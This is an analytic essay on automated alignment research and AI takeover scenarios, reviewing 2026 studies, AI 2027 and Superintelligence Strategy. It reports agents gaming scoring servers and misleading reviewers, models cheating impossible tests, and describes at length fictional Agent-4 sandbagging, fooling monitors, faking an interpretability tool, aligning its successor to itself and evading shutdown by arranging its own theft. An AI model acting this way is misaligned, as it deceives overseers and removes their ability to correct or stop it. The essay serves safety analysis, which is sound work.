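An early test in 2026 used a problem Aschenbrenner had worked on himself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered. A score of 0 means the strong student did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60 per cent and a student trained on correct answers scored 80, a student that scored 64.6 would have recovered 0.23 of the gap.

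According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents recovered 0.97 of the gap in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, beating the best score two of the researchers reached in seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents' best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

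The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that held the correct answers and returned a score. Nobody will have such a server for questions only a superintelligence can answer. The agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but capping submissions stopped such tricks only when the cap was extremely low.

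Other researchers used AI agents to repair misbehaviour directly. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and vulnerability to some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tried a similar approach on ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking.

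For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared the results and tried again.

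Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, ran simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and tried the winning methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

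Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to the larger models. In the simulated conversations, the chosen methods reduced almost every failure. This is good evidence that the agents had changed how the models behave, rather than just finding tricks to raise test scores.

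The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for the human proposals. But the best human proposal did much better than the human average, and Anthropic put the agents' best method only 20 per cent ahead of it. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

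The models' other abilities also declined somewhat. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions, but their samples were so small that a method could pass despite a drop of ten points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

One experiment came closer to Aschenbrenner's plan for a weaker AI to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions and found one that used around 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent.

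This is an impressive result for so little data, but the early version had already received some training on alignment. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same kind of simulated conversation used to produce the score, which probably inflated the result. In the paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen and colleagues add that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment, because they measured only these ten failures.

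They also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the cheating produced a winning method. But Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the model that confirmed suspected cheating, and the check relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing. These results therefore don't show how well the check would work on an agent that was trying hard to hide its cheating.

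Chen and colleagues warn that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents with no score to improve. Studying failures that appear only after days of independent work would also take much longer than a half-hour training run. Alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Aschenbrenner had the same worry in 2024, and the August study does not remove that worry because its problems were deliberately chosen to have fast, clear feedback.

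### Errors that honest researchers could miss

Aschenbrenner's question is about honesty, but a more troubling possibility is that the first automated researchers are entirely honest and still get the answer wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue that this could be enough to cause a catastrophe. They assume that the first agents are not secretly pursuing goals of their own.

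In this argument, the agents' job is to estimate how likely the next, more capable model is to be scheming. Nobody can measure this directly, because it isn't safe to give the model a chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. Researchers have to infer it from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Good judges may disagree about what that evidence implies, and they may all be wrong.

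Training makes such mistakes harder to catch. If people reward research that looks convincing to them, the remaining errors will tend to be ones they don't notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. In one example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being examined. Later alignment arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow at all.

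Many studies may not help if they share a flaw. Suppose ten studies all find that a model is safe, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing that it is scheming. The chance that all ten would miss it is about six in a million if they fail independently, but still 30 per cent if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption and fail together. Copies of one AI model have the same training and blind spots, so Bowkis and colleagues expect their errors to be more correlated than those of human researchers.

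Scientists normally have time to correct bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an "aether" until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Alignment researchers may not have that time, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues show that honesty is not enough to justify trust, but they do not measure how often honest automated researchers would make a fatal error. Human alignment research contains errors too, and no experiment has yet shown that research done by AI is worse than human research after careful review. Bowkis and colleagues can point to how models behave on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding problems. People can still catch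 many such errors fairly easily, as they did in the two Anthropic studies.

Thousands of automated researchers working together may also behave differently from a single one. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A company that had carefully tested one automated researcher would still need to test the whole group.

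### Whether the bets are paying off

Bowkis and colleagues see generalisation from easier tasks and scalable oversight as the two leading ways to make automated researchers reliable at tasks people can't properly judge. Aschenbrenner relies on the same two methods to align the somewhat-superhuman systems in the first place. If these methods fail, he loses both the trustworthy researchers and a way to check their work.

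Debate has had some success with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological topics that few people know well, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The researchers chose the judges so that about half began with the wrong general belief about the topic. After reading a debate, judges chose the true statement 57.6 per cent of the time, up from 41.3 per cent. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either side, did not help.

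Guessing would be right half the time, so even after the debate people did only a little better than chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. These mixed results are a problem for a plan in which AI systems increasingly supervise one another.

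Carro and colleagues also describe two results from 2026. In one, training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In the other, debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about weak supervisors, but it cites an earlier study of four oversight games in which debate did best but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. This matches Aschenbrenner's expectation that oversight would be useful across a modest gap between supervisor and system and less useful across a wide one.

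Research on generalisation has made clearer progress. In *Trust Functions* (2026), researchers trained a program to predict when a weak teacher model's answers were right from the model's internal activity. A stronger student model trained only on answers it predicted were right did almost as well as one trained on correct answers, in general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. Each student could then teach the next, with further gains at each step. Aschenbrenner's plan involves a similar chain of AI generations, but the first teachers in his chain are people, whose internal activity no program can read in this way.

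Success also varies between models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with very little data, unreliable rewards or substitutes for a correct answer. Some models learned skills that carried over to new problems, while others quickly reached high training scores by memorising. A small model that had failed in all three settings succeeded after they first trained it on worked examples of reasoning and more material from the subject. This is a modest step towards the science Aschenbrenner hoped for, which could predict when generalisation works.

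*Situational Awareness* argued that deep learning had turned out more benign than pessimists once feared. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* supports this view, putting the probability that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, produces a coherent misaligned system at 1 to 5 per cent, down from 5 to 10 per cent. But Aschenbrenner worried most about what models learn later, from trial and error on long tasks.

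All of this evidence comes from models that people can still mostly supervise. Jan Leike, who co-authored the weak-to-strong study and remains optimistic, conceded in January that researchers were doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. The results make it more plausible that AI can do much of the experimental work, but they are much weaker evidence on whether people could safely accept its judgment of a system nobody understands.

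### If people cannot trust the researchers

Suppose people can trust automated researchers with experiments that have a clear score but must check everything else themselves. If this checking limited alignment research to twice its ordinary speed, the research would need five years to match the decade of capability progress that Aschenbrenner expects in one year. A leader who wanted alignment to keep pace with capabilities would have to spread the intelligence explosion over those five years, far longer than even the two-year lead Aschenbrenner considers comfortable.

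In the hard case described earlier, slowing down was worthwhile only if it cut the risk of losing control from 60 per cent to below 48. Whether the leader should slow down therefore depends heavily on how much it trusts its automated researchers. Suppose a delay lowers the risk to 20 per cent if they are reliable, but only to 55 per cent if they aren't. The leader should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that they are reliable. If unreliable researchers instead gave false reassurance and raised the risk to 65 per cent, the chance that they are reliable would have to be above 38 per cent.

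If developers could not trust the AI's alignment research at all, that would undermine the rest of Aschenbrenner's advice. He says people cannot align superintelligence directly, so a few extra months of human research would not be enough. He also says developers need extremely high confidence before each large step in capability. If they can't get it from their own research or the AI's, his rule requires them to stop at somewhat-superhuman systems, perhaps for many years.

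A lead of a few months, or even two years, would be too short to cover such a stop unless rivals stopped as well, and he does not expect a treaty to hold them back. The United States would then have to break his safety rule or risk letting China overtake it. It might still want to stay ahead to deter or bargain with China, but it could no longer count on its lead to provide enough time to solve alignment.

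## Misalignment and overruled warnings in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tries something close to Aschenbrenner's plan, and it goes wrong. The company follows an approach that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set out at OpenAI in 2023, which is to use existing techniques to align a model that can do research, check whether they worked, and then have the model find better ways to align its successor. By April 2027, the first step has partly succeeded. The new model, Agent-3, isn't plotting against the company, but it isn't reliably honest either. Although the check is inconclusive, OpenBrain goes ahead and has Agent-3 look for better ways to align its successor.

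### How the models' goals go wrong

OpenBrain describes how its models should behave in a document called the Spec. It contains broad aims, such as helping the user and obeying the law, and a long list of detailed rules. Researchers can't write these goals directly into a model, so they can only train it, watch what it does and guess what it has learned.

A model first learns to predict text from the internet, which teaches it to imitate many kinds of authors. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the model harmless at this stage. Alignment training then turns it into a single character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and they assume that this works. The trouble starts when training rewards the model for completing long tasks by itself. This kind of training also worried Aschenbrenner.

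This training can gradually change what the assistant's principles mean to it. The model may come to think that a convenient turn of phrase isn't really a lie, or that helpfulness matters more than honesty when the two conflict. It may also start to value things that were once only useful. For example, it might at first gather resources and flatter people in order to be a better assistant. Working through that reason every time uses computing power, so training slowly removes this step, and the model keeps doing these things out of habit.

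Agent-2, which OpenBrain is training in January 2027, is still mostly aligned, though it flatters people a little and repeats the company's official opinions. The safety team finds that it might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, but this doesn't show whether it would want to.

Agent-3 is misaligned, although it has no plan to work against anyone. It tells white lies, hides its failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull experiments look exciting. It sometimes invents data before its honesty training and does so less often afterwards, but the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. It passes honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks, because people can check the answers and reward the true ones, but on politics and philosophy it tells people what they want to hear.

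More training may not fix this. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-3 to a teenager who has learned to nod while their parents lecture them. More lectures make the teenager better at nodding but don't change their opinions.

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through a much more intense version of the same training, in which huge teams of copies work on difficult tasks. It ends up wanting to succeed at tasks and advance AI research. It also wants knowledge and power, because these helped with almost everything it was trained to do. It obeys the Spec only when it must, as a profit-seeking chief executive obeys regulations. Unlike Agent-3, it is adversarially misaligned, meaning that it understands its goals differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to deceive the company to pursue them.

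Agent-4 doesn't need to do anything dramatic, because OpenBrain will let it design the next model, Agent-5, as long as it seems aligned. Agent-4 plans to use this to make Agent-5 loyal to it. Its own goals are a jumble that it doesn't fully understand, so instead of copying them, it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

A critique called *AI 2027 Response* objects that Agent-4 might be reluctant to build a more capable successor without strong guarantees about the successor's goals, and might sabotage the work instead. This is a good objection, because the story works only if alignment is too hard for OpenBrain but feasible for Agent-4 within about two months. The scenario contains part of an answer. Agent-4 consists of 300,000 fast, superhuman researchers, while OpenBrain has about ten human alignment specialists with access to the model. Agent-4 can also consider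 designs that contain copies of itself. But Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that aligning a successor might be difficult even for Agent-4, and that it might then prefer to escape.

Kokotajlo and colleagues repeatedly acknowledge that their whole account of the models' psychology is a guess. They chose one hypothesis because a scenario has to be concrete, and they think Agent-4 could plausibly care about people to some extent. The more general claim is easier to defend. If developers reward success on every task but can check honesty on only a few, they shouldn't expect models to stay honest whenever honesty conflicts with success.

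### Why each supervisor fails

People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so OpenBrain has Agent-2 do much of the monitoring. This makes the workload manageable but widens the gap in ability between the supervisor and the model it supervises.

People also can't read Agent-3's thoughts. The models of 2025 reasoned by writing text and rereading it, so researchers could often follow their reasoning. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers from its internal computations back into itself, a method the scenario calls neuralese. A word fragment carries about 17 bits, and neuralese could carry over a thousand times more. Neuralese lets the model think for longer without writing anything down, but to follow its reasoning, researchers must ask it to translate or try to interpret the numbers themselves.

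Much of the story depends on this engineering choice. When it was published, *AI 2027* took the view that no leading company used neuralese in its best models, because neuralese makes training less efficient. It predicted that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks by April 2027. It also says that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the outlook will be considerably better.

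Agent-3 then has to supervise Agent-4. It tries, to some extent, to align Agent-4 to the Spec, but it can't tell whether it has succeeded or only appears to have. It has had little training in alignment research, where results are hard to score, and the company has taught it to share the company's optimism. Agent-3 therefore resembles the automated researchers that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, which aren't scheming but still misjudge a more capable successor.

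Agent-3 tests Agent-4 with fake opportunities to misbehave, but these are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's ordinary work, so Agent-4 can recognise them and act aligned. OpenBrain also trains Agent-4 on Agent-3's verdicts, which teaches Agent-4 what looks good to Agent-3. Copies of Agent-4 help with the supervision, but their goals drift along with those of the model they supervise.

By the time Agent-5 arrives, OpenBrain is using three older models to monitor it. Agent-2 and Agent-3 are far too weak, and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 is also cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, so the company sees little point in paying more for a less capable monitor and leaves most of the work to Agent-2. Only Agent-4 and Agent-5 understand the new methods well enough to build a better version of Agent-3. OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 for both the next model and the means of checking it, so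 one scheming generation has ruined the whole chain of oversight.

### The case against Agent-4

Agent-4 is more or less caught in September 2027, when Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise normally makes a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing poor work and that the noise interferes with its effort to hold back.

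The second piece of evidence comes from interpretability probes, small programs that OpenBrain has trained to detect patterns in a model's internal activity associated with bad behaviour. They show Agent-4 thinking a lot about deception and AI takeover. Agent-4 has to think about these subjects when it does safety research, but the probes also raise alarms during its other work.

The safety team has also deliberately trained some misaligned test models, which pretend to be aligned during training and testing and then behave very differently in use. OpenBrain's methods can't reliably detect or remove this behavior. Agent-4 could therefore be scheming and still pass OpenBrain's tests, though this doesn't prove that it is.

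The researchers circulate a memo and ask OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4. They want to go back to Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent model, even if that model is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but none of the evidence is conclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee that includes both officials and company leaders.

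The researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Their opponents answer that both the probes and the tests are prone to false alarms. They add that even a misaligned Agent-4 couldn't do much harm on secure computers with Agent-3 watching it.

The point about false alarms is reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that a committee member starts with a 20 per cent estimate that Agent-4 is scheming. If the probes had a 90 per cent chance of raising this many alarms with a scheming model and a 50 per cent chance with a harmless one, the member's estimate should rise to 31 per cent. If the chance with a harmless model were only 5 per cent, the estimate should rise to 82 per cent. Two sensible people who assume different false-alarm rates could therefore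 hear the same briefing and disagree about whether it proved much.

The claim that Agent-4 is under control is much weaker, because the opponents are relying on cybersecurity that Agent-4 itself runs for OpenBrain. Agent-4 is also far more capable than the model monitoring it.

A member who ends up at 31 per cent must still decide whether that is high enough to stop. The decision depends on the considerations in the earlier formula, including how bad it would be for China to win, and on who has the burden of proof. Since April, OpenBrain has put that burden on the people who are worried, because its methods seem to work, whereas Anthropic's advice in 2023 put it on the people who were not worried.

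### The vote to continue

The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

OpenBrain changes the Spec and briefly retrains Agent-4 with a new technique. Agent-4 keeps the same goals but becomes more careful, so the warning signs go away and the leadership is happy to believe that the danger is gone.

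The test models had already shown why the clean results were weak evidence. In the example above, suppose a scheming model would look clean after the fixes 90 per cent of the time and a harmless one always would. The committee member's estimate should then fall only from 31 to 29 per cent. To learn more, OpenBrain would need a test that scheming models usually fail.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's own researchers notice the misalignment, a newspaper reports it and a committee debates it. After the vote, weaker models flag some of Agent-4's lies. Agent-4 says its research is too complicated for people to understand, which is only partly true, and the alignment team grows more suspicious. The company ignores the team's urgent memos, along with many others.

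The evidence disappears only when Agent-5 arrives in November. It understands office politics better than any person and knows what evidence would make the committee stop, so it makes sure none turns up. It also produces reassuring evidence, including a fake interpretability tool that gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Since the committee already decided that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since, anyone who still suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

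Kokotajlo and colleagues think December 2027 is probably the last month when people have a plausible chance of keeping control. The takeover comes in 2030, after years in which the AI has cured diseases and made people rich. Each year without a disaster makes people trust it more, but the AI is only waiting until it is sure to win.

The scenario shouldn't be taken as a prediction that researchers will get such a warning. In a footnote, its authors say they find it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, because it is already somewhat superhuman at coding and AI research. They are also unsure how hard a real company would look. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later AI Futures Project scenario set in the same fictional world, OpenBrain devotes only about 3 per cent of its computing power to alignment.

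### What the slowdown ending needs

In the other ending, the committee has the same evidence but votes 6–4 to slow down, swayed by public anger and its members' own fears. Only two of the ten members need to change sides, so a small political change separates human extinction from a future in which people stay in control.

The vote doesn't settle whether Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running but locks the memory its copies share, so the copies have to message each other in English. They can no longer easily coordinate, and many must invent new lies to support old ones. Weaker models read all the messages, and the alignment team uses the lies it finds to train a better lie detector. The company had largely ignored its earlier detectors because they raised too many false alarms.

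OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it about five times as much alignment expertise. The researchers take saved copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its research. At first the copies all claim that the work is too complicated to explain, but when the researchers keep asking for details, the copies contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to understand the computations inside AI models and has been hiding this so that it can use the knowledge to align its successor to itself. This gives OpenBrain the proof it needed to shut Agent-4 down.

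Questioning witnesses separately often works on people because they can't agree on a story in advance. It may work less well on copies of one model. They share training and habits, so they might invent the same lie without talking to each other, as Agent-4's copies do with their first answer. The researchers succeed because the later answers differ, which was not guaranteed.

OpenBrain then needs a replacement, and it builds four models in about six months.

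| Model | Date | Can people follow its reasoning? | Is it aligned? | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | Yes | No | 20 |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Yes | Yes | About 70 |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Not fully, but Safer-2 can | Researchers think so | 200 |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | No | Researchers disagree | Not given |

Safer-1 reasons in English, and OpenBrain avoids training it to make its thoughts look nice, since that would teach it to hide the bad ones. It is much less useful than Agent-4, which had reached an AI research progress multiplier of 70. It is also misaligned, because its training rewards much the same things as Agent-4's did. But people can read its reasoning, so they would quickly notice any serious plot.

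Reading the model's thoughts also helps researchers improve its training. They try many training methods, read what each model is thinking and compare this with the Spec. After training many misaligned models, they find a method that rewards having the intended goals instead of appearing to have them. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest it might include making models less aware of when they are in training, having them debate each other, and raising alignment's share of the training budget from about 1 per cent to 40 per cent. This method produces Safer-2, the first model in the series that is both readable and aligned.

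The ending's most optimistic technical assumption is probably the speed of this work, which takes about three months from the vote to Safer-2. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that hundreds of top researchers would need many years to do it alone, so AI systems do most of the thinking and all of the coding. The slowdown ending therefore depends on automated alignment research as much as Aschenbrenner does. Its main advantage is that people can read what the automated researchers are thinking, at least for the first two models.

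That advantage soon disappears. Safer-3 uses a more advanced design that people can't fully follow, and they rely on Safer-2 to check it. By Safer-4, which is superintelligent, AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the argument that the model is safe. The alignment team knows it wouldn't discover a mistake until it was too late. Some researchers ask for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. Superintelligence arrives only four months later than in the race ending.

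DeepCent makes the wrong choice at the same point. It suspects that its model is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. Chinese leaders choose a quick alignment method that everyone in the room finds convincing, and it fails. The model later passes a set of alignment tests provided by American diplomats. The Americans suspect it of sabotaging the tests, since it may have been in charge of DeepCent's security for some time.

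Even this ending is only a partial success for alignment. The misaligned Chinese system secretly bargains with Safer-4 and gets a share of the resources in space. People keep control of the Earth partly because the stronger of the two superintelligences happens to be aligned with them.

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 depends on a committee willing to act on uncertain evidence, proof of misalignment soon afterwards, a shutdown that works, and a replacement AI whose reasoning researchers can read and which they can align in a few months. If each step had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, all four would happen only 24 per cent of the time. Someone who finds each step fairly likely could therefore still think the whole sequence unlikely. The true chances could be much higher or lower, and people might also keep control in some other way.

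Kokotajlo and colleagues largely agree. They say the ending makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment and represents muddling through with luck, rude awakenings and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They add that Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, seem to be aiming for something like it, and ask these companies to describe in similar detail how they expect to succeed.

### Whether Agent-4 would let itself be shut down

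The shutdown may be the least believable step. Agent-4 lets OpenBrain lock its memory and then switch it off, even though it is better than any person at AI research and hacking, runs the company's security, and knows that people suspect it.

When a reader raised this objection, one of the scenario's authors called it the best the group had received so far. The author replied that Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but much worse at office politics, that an early escape attempt would have been very risky, and that the committee might have decided out of Agent-4's sight. The author also argued that if Agent-4 were persuasive enough to change the vote, the race ending would follow, so the objection makes the slowdown ending less likely but not impossible.

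The reader replied that doing nothing was risky for Agent-4 too. It could have prepared a way out, let a competitor steal it, or quietly helped the people who wanted to continue. Locking the shared memory would also take planning and testing that would be hard to hide from the system in charge of security. The author accepted that these strategies were plausible, though not necessarily low-risk, and said that nobody had tried them in the group's tabletop exercises, which might reflect the players' lack of imagination.

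In the 2026 scenario, AI Futures Project explored what might happen if Agent-4 did resist. OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind. This change addresses a complaint in *AI 2027 Response* that *AI 2027* paid too little attention to other American companies. Alignment is slightly easier than in the original, and the government reacts somewhat more competently. The public is already alarmed because a competitor's model knowingly removed a safety check from hospital software and four patients died.

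Agent-4 sees that OpenBrain may shut it down, and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its model before anyone acts. The US government then has Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 isn't. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to everything suspicious Elara-3 has ever done. Human scientists find the results ambiguous.

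The White House orders the shutdown anyway, because it won't keep running a system that is more likely than not to be misaligned. This standard is more cautious than the one OpenBrain's leaders apply in the slowdown ending, where they wait for proof. The shutdown doesn't help, because Agent-4 already has copies elsewhere. Agent-4 offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and over a dozen countries accept. After a military crisis, the AI systems make a deal. People survive and keep the Earth, but misaligned systems get three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

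In comments published with the scenario, Kokotajlo admits a flaw in the original slowdown ending: Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", when he thinks it would probably fight back somehow. He also finds the new story a little too fast and too optimistic. He says the United States might have kept racing, or the crisis might have led to a world war.

The new scenario can't show how likely resistance is, since its author decided what Agent-4 would attempt and whether it would work. It also changes the number of companies, so the worse outcome isn't due to the resistance alone. But it identifies a practical weakness in the plan to slow down once the evidence is good enough. OpenBrain gives Agent-4 control of its security before checking whether Agent-4 can be trusted. A company that wants to be able to shut a model down would have to keep control of its own security from the start, and accept the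 drawbacks before it has any evidence that something is wrong.

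## Loss of control as one risk among several in Superintelligence Strategy

In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten Americans decides whether to keep Agent-4 running. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival governments to interfere with decisions like that. They argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state has reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival can control what it builds. A foreign government could therefore have good reason to interfere even if nobody could prove Agent-4 was misaligned.

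### Three dangers and three ways to lose control

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang divide the dangers of advanced AI into strategic competition, terrorism and loss of control. Strategic competition is both economic and military. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI could do most jobs, a country's computing power might matter as much as its workforce does today. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the strategy's critics, that a state with superhuman AI engineers might also invent missile defences or cyberweapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. Terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure.

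The paper describes three ways people might lose control. The slowest is erosion of control, in which people voluntarily hand over decisions to AI because they can't compete otherwise. If a shipping company lets AI set its prices and routes and undercuts its competitors, they have to do the same or lose customers. Eventually people may be unable to overrule the AI in practice, even though they still have the formal right to, because they no longer understand its decisions and couldn't run the business without it. Every system in this example could be aligned, in the sense that it does what its owner wants.

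A second possibility is that an AI agent gets loose on the internet, gathers resources and copies itself. Stopping it might require shutting down more of the economy than any government would be willing to. The agent might escape by itself, but Mowshowitz expects that some people would release one carelessly or on purpose.

The third is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja define as "fully autonomous AI research and development", unlike today's research, in which AI assists people. A recursion could set off an intelligence explosion, and it is dangerous because AI systems would design their own successors with very little human oversight. It is also the quickest way to get far ahead of rivals, so a state in a race might start one even if its leaders thought they would probably lose control.

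Only the recursion closely resembles what happens in *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner's plan for superalignment also mainly addresses this kind of danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang view loss of control more broadly, and part of the risk they describe would remain even if the technical problem of alignment were solved.

### Which part of the strategy meets which danger

The strategy has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. They match the dangers only roughly.

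| Danger | Main response |
|---|---|
| Strategic competition | Deterrence of any bid for dominance, and competitiveness through chip factories and military AI |
| Terrorism | Nonproliferation: tracking chips, guarding models and blocking harmful requests |
| Erosion of control | Competitiveness, through legal duties for AI agents and care in military command |
| AI agents on the loose | Nonproliferation, plus a rule that other AI systems should not do business with them |
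| Intelligence recursion | Deterrence, with some technical safeguards under nonproliferation |

Nonproliferation is mostly about people whom states cannot reliably deter. Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a forum post that accompanied the paper, recommends inspecting datacentres, watching them with tamper-evident cameras and recording who owns each advanced chip. It also recommends that companies prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

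He puts much less weight on keeping out other superpowers, which he calls a daunting task. This fits the rest of the strategy, because states can only deter one another if they can see and damage one another's projects. But if a foreign state can break into a datacentre, a very capable model may be able to break out of it. OpenBrain's trouble with Agent-4 suggests that a company needs strong security against its own models, and it isn't clear that it could build this without also making sabotage harder. A commenter on the post made the related objection that ordinary improvements in computer security would tend to spread until the datacentres were fully fortified, whatever the states had agreed.

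Superintelligence Strategy does the least to address erosion of control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that AI agents should have a duty to take reasonable care toward the public, to care for the interests of the person they act for, and not to lie. They would leave most other questions to the market. These duties could prevent some harm, but an agent that meets all of them can still make its owner dependent on it.

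The advice on competitiveness may make this problem worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a country's strength to depend on how successfully it adopts AI, and they call AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential. They want states to be careful about using AI in military command, but a state that leaves more decisions to humans may fall behind one that doesn't. Sabotage would not help, because there is no single project to attack.

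### Why rivals would object in either case

The paper's case for deterrence rests on the claim that a superintelligence endangers other states whether its builder keeps or loses control of it. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks applies this to the United States, calling American superintelligence an existential threat to rival states "regardless of whether it is controlled". The argument applies equally to a Chinese superintelligence. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, he and his co-authors ask Americans to imagine how they would respond if China were about to build one first.

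The formula used earlier for the leader can be adapted to show how the argument looks to a rival. Let p be the probability that the state building superintelligence loses control of it. The rival gives that outcome a value of 0, and gives a value of v to a superintelligence that the other state controls. Letting the project finish is then worth

(1 − p)v

The next table uses the illustrative risks from the earlier cases. Its last three columns give the value of letting the project finish for a bitter enemy (v = 0.1), an ordinary rival (v = 0.3) and an ally (v = 0.8).

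| Alignment is | p | Enemy | Rival | Ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
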